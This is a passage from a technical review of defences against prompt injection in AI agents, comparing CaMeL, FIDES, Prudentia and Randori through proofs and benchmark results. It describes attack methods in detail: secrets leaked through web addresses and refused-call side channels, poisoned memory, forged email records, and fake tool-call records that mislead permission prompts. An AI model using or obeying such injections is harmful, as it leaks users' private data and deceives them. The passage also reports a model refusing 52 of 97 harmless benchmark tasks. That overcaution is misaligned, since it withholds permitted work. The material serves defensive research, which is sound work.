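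Removing a tool can change the verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan emails the attacker a secret by design, and an injection also puts that secret into a web address. This counts as secure because the reference agent discloses the same secret. If the developer removes only the email tool, the reference agent no longer discloses the secret, and the web request counts as a leak. A developer who changes an agent's tools therefore has to check the proof again.

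### Verdicts on the dual-model pattern

In the dual-model pattern, an injection can corrupt only the quarantined model's answers. Dongol lets the attacker choose each answer, and that choice may depend on anything the quarantined model has received.

In his test plan, the agent reads Alice's private notes and an email from the attacker, passes both to the quarantined model, asks it for a reply, and sends that reply to the attacker. Without labels, the agent leaks the notes, because the injection gets the quarantined model to quote them.

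With CaMeL-style labels, the answer counts as private because the quarantined model had access to the notes, so the monitor blocks it. This is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because the monitor blocks every reply, whether honest or malicious.

Labels can do better than that result suggests. In this plan the honest reply depends only on the email, so the quarantined model didn't need the notes. If the plan passed it only the email, the reply would be labelled public, the monitor would allow it, and the model would have nothing private to quote. This doesn't work when the reply has to draw on private data, for instance to suggest a time when Alice is free. The developer then has to decide what the agent may release.

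The labelled agent also leaks if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, because a refused reply can still quote the notes. The attacker learns nothing here from seeing only that the monitor refused an email, because the monitor refuses every time.

But even the name of a refused tool can reveal a secret. In another example, a private setting of Alice's determines whether the agent may use an internal logging tool. An injection makes the agent try the tool. The attacker normally sees nothing, but if an error message shows that the monitor refused the call, he learns the setting. Refusals can also show up in public logs or in counters used to limit how often someone may use a service. Developers would be wise to keep the details of refused calls out of anything an outsider can read.

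Reading can leak secrets in a similar way. An injected program can open one of two pages on the attacker's server depending on a secret, and the server records which one was opened. A monitor that checks only outgoing calls misses this because the agent has sent no message.

The third version of the plan keeps the labels but branches on the quarantined model's answer to send the attacker either 1 or 0. It leaks at both the event and the step level. Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode and hasn't yet tested whether strict mode closes this channel.

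### The other verdicts

He judged 25 small agents in all, using Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. The proofs run to about 31,600 lines, and Anthropic's Claude Code helped to write them. These are the verdicts not covered so far:

| Agent | Injection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to every email with the calendar | Send the calendar again, or send the email's own text back | Secure |
| Sends the calendar once the sender repeats a request | Send it without a repeat | Secure |
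| Reads a second email if the first isn't a meeting request | Send the calendar after the first | Secure |
| Posts a private report publicly in response to one kind of email | Email the report instead | Secure |
| May fetch only a newsletter | Fetch the newsletter, or the attacker's address with a secret | Secure against these two |
| May send one email, and sends it before reading | Send any email | Secure |
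| May send one email, and reads first | Send the reset code before the planned reply | Leaks |
| Sends the attacker's email back to him | Replace the stored email with a secret | Leaks, unless the software discards the injected change |
| Marks untrusted text so that the model won't obey it | Fetch an address that contains a secret | Leaks, unless the model respects the marks |

Several of the secure verdicts cover only the injection in the table. For example, an attacker could use a different injection to tell the newsletter agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and the attacker's address if it is 1. The monitor allows the first request and refuses the second, so someone who can see whether a request went out learns the bit.

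The last row applies to Spotlighting, which the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues also defeated. In this threat model, the attacker may assume a language model that decodes any reversible marking and follows the instructions in the text. The marking works only if the real language model doesn't follow instructions in marked text, and no proof about the surrounding software can guarantee that.

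### Three real attacks in the model

Dongol also modelled three attacks that researchers had reported, and in each case the fix limits what the agent can do.

In the first, a user asks an agent to look at the open issues on her public GitHub repository. One issue tells the agent to publish data from her private repositories, and the agent does so by proposing a code change that anyone can read. A fence that takes away the tool for proposing changes stops this, but the agent would need that tool if the user also wanted it to fix the issues.

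The second is SpAIware, in which a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory. In the model, the attack still works if the fence revokes image loading after the agent reads a web page but not after its memory loads. Treating the memory as untrusted stops the attack, but the agent then loses both image loading and the tool for saving memories as soon as its memory loads. Every conversation begins by loading the memory, so the assistant could hardly use either feature.

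The third uses tool descriptions from a malicious supplier. If the agent reads them after a trusted planner has written the plan, the fence can revoke every tool except the one needed for the email Alice asked for. Revoking only the malicious supplier's tools isn't enough, because the descriptions can contain instructions to misuse another supplier's email tool. The theorem doesn't cover the reported attack, because the model that read the descriptions also did the planning.

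### Gaps that matter in practice

The most serious omission from Dongol's proofs is hijacking that leaks nothing. An agent that deletes the user's files or pays the wrong account may reveal no information, so it can be relatively secure and still do a lot of damage. LLMbda's trust labels cover such actions if the tools require trusted arguments and the plan doesn't endorse the attacker's data. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the comparison with a reference agent to such actions. In most of the cases it classifies as insecure, the monitor allows an injected call that the reference agent could never make.

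Another gap in the proofs affects any agent that searches the web or queries a service an attacker controls. In Dongol's model, a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and new content arrives through separate reads whose text the attacker has fixed in advance. A real server sees the request before it answers, so an attacker who controls it can learn any private data in the request and tailor the reply. Such exchanges are routine for browsing agents, so the proofs establish little about them.

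The proofs assume a trusted planner, which excludes many current products. Tool descriptions, pasted text and stored memories can bring hostile text to a planner. An agent whose model chooses each action after reading the previous result has no fixed plan, and therefore no reference agent to compare it with. The proofs therefore do not cover the planning model in Google Chrome or the agents in GitHub's workflows. They also do not cover systems of several agents, where separate protections can fail when combined.

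The proofs don't cover a model whose decision to obey an injected instruction depends on a secret or on the monitor's response. Attackers can easily write conditional instructions, such as "if the balance is above $10,000, fetch this page", and ordinary agents often try something else after a refusal. This gap matters most for defences that let some injected calls through, such as lists of approved addresses. It is probably less dangerous behind a complete fence, because the monitor refuses every injected call, whatever made the model attempt it. Dongol leaves the proof of this to future work.

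## Security weighed against tasks completed

A monitor that refuses every action leaks nothing, so a proof of security means little without a count of the tasks the agent can still complete. That count depends heavily on which tasks are requested, because preventing the planner from reading untrusted content leaves some unaffected and makes others impossible.

### Tasks with the same steps whatever the data

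Costa and colleagues draw this line formally. They describe a task as a request, a set of tools and a range of starting states, where a state is everything the agent might find in the user's mailbox, calendar and files. For a state d, let T(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, ending in an answer, that would do what the user wants. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

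```
T(d₁) ∩ T(d₂) ∩ T(d₃) ∩ ... ≠ ∅
```

If no sequence does, the task is data-dependent.

"Send today's schedule to my boss" is data-independent when the assistant already has the boss's address. Reading the calendar and emailing the result are the right actions every day, provided that a variable counts as the same argument whatever its value. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent because the agent needs a booking tool if the only item is "book a table for Friday" and a payment tool if it is "pay the electrician".

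A planner that gets no information from its tools can do only data-independent tasks, where the right calls don't depend on what the tools return. If a task requires different calls depending on which of two lists the user has, the planner's input is the same in both cases, so any sequence it picks will be wrong for one of the lists. A better model wouldn't help, because it would still lack the information needed to choose.

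This argument applies fully to a planner that only passes variables from one tool to the next. It applies only partly to FIDES, which lets the planner inspect a yes-or-no answer, and to CaMeL, which lets the planner write a condition for the controller to evaluate later. Both methods work only if the planner can list the alternatives in advance, and both let an attacker influence which branch is taken.

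Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. They split the data-independent ones according to whether a quarantined model has to read something along the way, for instance to write a summary. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Environment | Data-independent, no reader needed | Data-independent, reader needed | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
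| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

Workspace tasks should therefore be much easier for a split agent than banking tasks, and a score from one environment does not reliably predict scores in the others.

### FIDES in 2025

Costa and colleagues published one of the first measurements of this trade-off, mostly using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attack texts included the names of the tools needed for the attacker's goal. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks, excluding cases the team thought AgentDojo had misjudged.

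| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Variables only, with policies | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

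Adding policies to an ordinary agent severely reduced the number of tasks it completed in every environment except travel, where many tools are allowed even after the agent has read something untrusted. FIDES lost less because untrusted content usually stayed out of its planner's context. With policies on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent, averaged over the four environments. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, instead of GPT-4o, the lead grew to 16 points, and the share of travel tasks FIDES completed rose from 41% to 68%.

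The variables-only planner should have failed every task that requires reading untrusted text, but it passed some by guessing, and others because the benchmark checked too little or because doing nothing was the right answer. It guessed in a task where the user wants the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were in variables. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading further, which counted as completing the task.

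### The banking experiment

In a newer comparison, Garby and colleagues tested their own agent, Randori, with its policies always on, and CaMeL with its policies on and off. They used AgentDojo's banking suite, which has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, or 144 pairs. They ran every task three times without an attack, for 48 runs per model, and planned three runs of every pair.

They also sorted the pairs by what the attacker needs. In 97, the attack needs a call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment when the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the user's own plan could contain everything the attacker needs.

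| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted, 97 pairs | Attacks resisted, 47 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 291 of 291 | 139 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, no policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
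| CaMeL, no policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL, with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

Policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half. Randori let through 2 of 1,296 attacks, both involving the forged payment file, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

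CaMeL's policies added very little measurable security here. With GPT-5.2 and no policies, CaMeL already resisted every attack on the 47 harder pairs. In two thirds of the pairs, the attack fails against any planner that writes its plan before reading, and most of the other attacks seem to have failed because their texts were weak. It would be a mistake for a developer to switch the policies off on this evidence alone, because AgentDojo has few attacks of the kind the policies are meant to stop.

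The comparison between the two agents is less solid than the table suggests. Many CaMeL runs never finished. With GPT-5.2 and no policies, only 99 of the 291 planned runs on the easier pairs did. The sample is also small, at sixteen tasks. With GPT-5.2, the 95% intervals run from about 56% to 94% for Randori, 43% to 90% for CaMeL without policies and 11% to 64% for CaMeL with them. The data can't show that Randori beats CaMeL without policies. The halving when CaMeL's policies are added is more believable than its interval suggests, because it appeared with both models and on the same tasks.

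Garby and colleagues also have a stake in the result, since they built Randori, wrote its instructions and reran CaMeL themselves. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may endorse untrusted values. Without endorsement, Randori completed 62.5% of tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5, still well above CaMeL's 37.5%. Endorsement therefore explains only part of the gap, and the smaller set of policies may explain some of the rest.

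Other systems lose a similar amount. In tests by Girrens and Wang, label checks cut SPA's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% in the version with successive requests. They attribute the drop to plans that pass untrusted results to tools that require trusted input. SPA ran on a small model, but the same rule would apply to a larger one.

### How often the agent has to ask

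These scores treat a blocked action as a failure, although a real assistant could ask the user. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives the secured agent no help from a user, yet scores the undefended agent as if a user had approved everything it did. Commercial agents such as GitHub Copilot ask before many consequential actions, so the team, which overlaps with the one behind FIDES, counted how many questions the agents asked the user.

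The first measure is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each, where k = 0 means it never interrupts the user.

Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. The FIDES planner isn't given the policies and gets feedback about them only when the controller blocks a call. Prudentia's planner gets each tool's policy in the tool's description and tracks the label on its own context. Before it opens a variable, it must state why it needs to and which calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, and if the user does, its context stays trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

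With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the averages over five runs were:

| Agent | Tasks completed, unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Ordinary agent that asks when a policy fails | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

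Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed. With no approvals, it completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with a user approving every step. On WASP, a benchmark where the agent only has to comment on a post or upvote it, Prudentia requested no approvals and no attack worked. Injections diverted the ordinary agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site.

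Prudentia needs a capable planner. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without approvals than plain FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%). It also used far more text and, on GPT-4o, cost about four to ten times as much as the ordinary agent with labels, though still less than seven US cents per task.

### Whether the user's answer is worth anything

Kolluri and colleagues counted how often agents asked for approval, but didn't test how users would respond. They ran the agents on harmless tasks and assumed that a user would approve every action. For attacks on AgentDojo, they assumed that a user would notice and refuse, so the absence of successful attacks there depends partly on that assumption. They cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many security prompts stop reading them, but they didn't test how quickly this happens with agents. A drop from 52 approvals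 to 7 should help a tired user, but these results don't show by how much.

Endorsing an email also takes more care than approving an action. If an attacker adds an eleventh item to the to-do list, a payment to his own account, a user who approves each action separately sees the payment and the account number. A user who endorses the whole email has to spot the extra line in the text, and once he endorses the email, the planner treats that line as trusted. Prudentia saves the most questions in cases where each answer has the greatest consequences.

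Even a careful user can be misled by an agent's request for permission. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, using the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. The attacker's description of the change imitates the agent's own record of a tool call with a harmless-looking result. The model then treats the code as already fetched and checked. All three agents asked for permission before merging, but the reasons they showed the developer described the harmless version. The developer could have caught the attack by reading the code, but he had delegated that review to the agent.

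None of those agents separated untrusted reading from privileged action. Kolluri and colleagues expect that labels could make such questions harder to fake, but they leave the design of the prompts to future work.

### What a score of zero can show

If an attack succeeds 0 times in 141 runs, its true success rate could still be several per cent. Garby and colleagues calculated that a perfect score on the 47 harder pairs is compatible with a resistance rate as low as 92.4%, because running the same pair three times adds little information beyond the first run. Even this calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the benchmark's, but real attackers can use different ones.

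An attack success rate of zero may also be due to the model rather than the defence. Choi and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 935 ordinary injections against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and only 0.2% succeeded, so almost any defence added to that model would look excellent. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a rate of zero for undefended GPT-5.5 agents, but warn against treating this as evidence of general robustness. They also found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associates AgentDojo's settings with attacks. A model that recognises the test can therefore have both a lower attack success rate and a lower task completion rate.

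Labels can also make a result look better than it is. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. FIDES therefore started with a list of the fields an attacker might write to. In a real office, someone has to draw up that list without seeing the attacks first.

This matters little for the claim that an attacker can't add an action, because that claim rests on an argument from the design. A benchmark run mainly tests whether the software matches the design. Even one successful attack would be informative, as it was when CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that carried out whatever a file requested. No such argument covers corrupted values and false evidence unless a policy blocks them, so a run with no successful attacks of those kinds shows only that the particular texts tested failed.

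### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises researchers for still using older attacks to test newer defences that control an agent's actions. It tests Progent, which doesn't separate untrusted reading from privileged action.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacks ten defences, including CaMeL. Its program gives a strong language model a list of injections with their success rates. The model infers what kind of defence might be blocking them and writes a new injection. The only feedback is whether the injection succeeds. After six rounds, the program keeps the best new injection.

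The search made filters much less effective. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the search succeeded 28.0% of the time. The attack success rate against DRIFT, which fixes a plan but also uses a model to judge instructions, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, and rewording alone shouldn't defeat it if its policies are right. But on four of the five models, it reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack more than any other defence did.

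*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests agents whose output has to stay within a policy for the task. Adaptive attacks never succeeded when the researchers supplied the right policy, but when a language model picked the policy, they breached about 10% of the banking scenarios, more than fixed attacks had. A split agent whose planner writes its own endorsements similarly depends on a model's judgement, although that model hasn't read the attacker's text.

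The most damaging result for split designs comes from Choi and colleagues, whose attack uses fake data rather than instructions to the agent. In an email record, the mail system fills in the sender, but anyone can write the body. The attack makes part of the body look like a second record with a different sender. Ordinary software reads one email with an odd body, but a language model often reads two, one apparently from a colleague. The attack can work even when the fake record's punctuation is wrong, so escaping special characters, the standard remedy in conventional software, doesn't prevent it.

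This is a data-flow attack, and it can also steer a branch, because the forged record leads the quarantined model to a false answer. Choi and colleagues added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Success of the forged-data attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| CaMeL, no policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0.0% |

The split halved the attack success rate, and normal policies hardly reduced it further. Strict mode then cut it from 23.1% to zero. Since strict mode only adds tracking of conditions, this suggests that many of these attacks worked by changing a decision rather than supplying an argument. But strict mode also blocks legitimate actions, as it did with the delivery note.

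Choi and colleagues didn't test FIDES, which can store an email's body separately from its sender. This separation should make the forgery harder, at least when the quarantined model receives only the body.

Their attacks were also fixed in advance, and AutoDojo's search lasted only six rounds. A search on the scale that Nasr and colleagues used, aimed at false values and false evidence, would be a much harder test for CaMeL and FIDES, but none of these studies includes one.

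### Will better planners recover the lost tasks?

One view is that the split reduces the number of tasks completed only temporarily, until models improve. FIDES improved when o1 replaced GPT-4o, and Prudentia's score without approvals rose from 42.5% with GPT-4o to about 59% with o3-mini and o4-mini and 72.7% with GPT-5. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same trend on industrial maintenance jobs, where putting CaMeL in each agent caused an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across all models but 13.4 for the two strongest.

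Those maintenance runs had no policies, so the whole loss came from planning before seeing any results. Most failures involved an extra step that the planner could have known to include only after seeing a result. In several others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something close, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. A better planner can write checks for such surprises and learn what its tools return. The planners couldn't manage at all until the researchers added the format of every result to the tool descriptions.

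The opposing view is that many tasks inherently conflict with security. TypeGuard, an agent whose type system enforces similar policies, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo with its policies off and 8 of 21 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with policies on. TypeGuard's developers, quoted by Garby and colleagues, say that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggest asking the user. CaMeL's banking results fit this view, because with policies on it completed 18 of 48 runs with either GPT-5.2 or MiMo-v2.5 as the planner.

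The two camps partly test different policies. Costa and colleagues say that a perfect planner under their rules should complete all 77 of the 97 tasks that are data-independent, but that those rules don't check tool arguments. If the agent is asked to email Bob a document using an address from some notes, such rules would let it send the document to whatever address the notes contain. Kolluri and colleagues adopted the same rules for Prudentia. The difference in policies may explain why FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks with policies on, using the older GPT-4o, while CaMeL completed 37.5% using GPT-5.2.

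Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the request specifies, which makes the disagreement easier to see. Some requests specify both the action and its details, such as "change my address to" followed by the address. Some name the action but leave a detail to be found, such as "pay the bill in this file". Others leave even the action open, such as "do everything on my to-do list".

Better planners should eventually handle nearly all the fully specified requests. Paying the bill is harder to classify because the task is data-independent, so a planner can write the program without seeing any data, but a policy that requires a trusted account number will still block the payment, however good the planner is. The to-do list task is data-dependent, and better planning alone won't make it safe.

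The split reduces task completion most on the requests that attackers exploit most easily. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user had left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups of requests. Some of the tasks that a secured agent fails are therefore ones that an ordinary agent could complete only by obeying whoever wrote the list.
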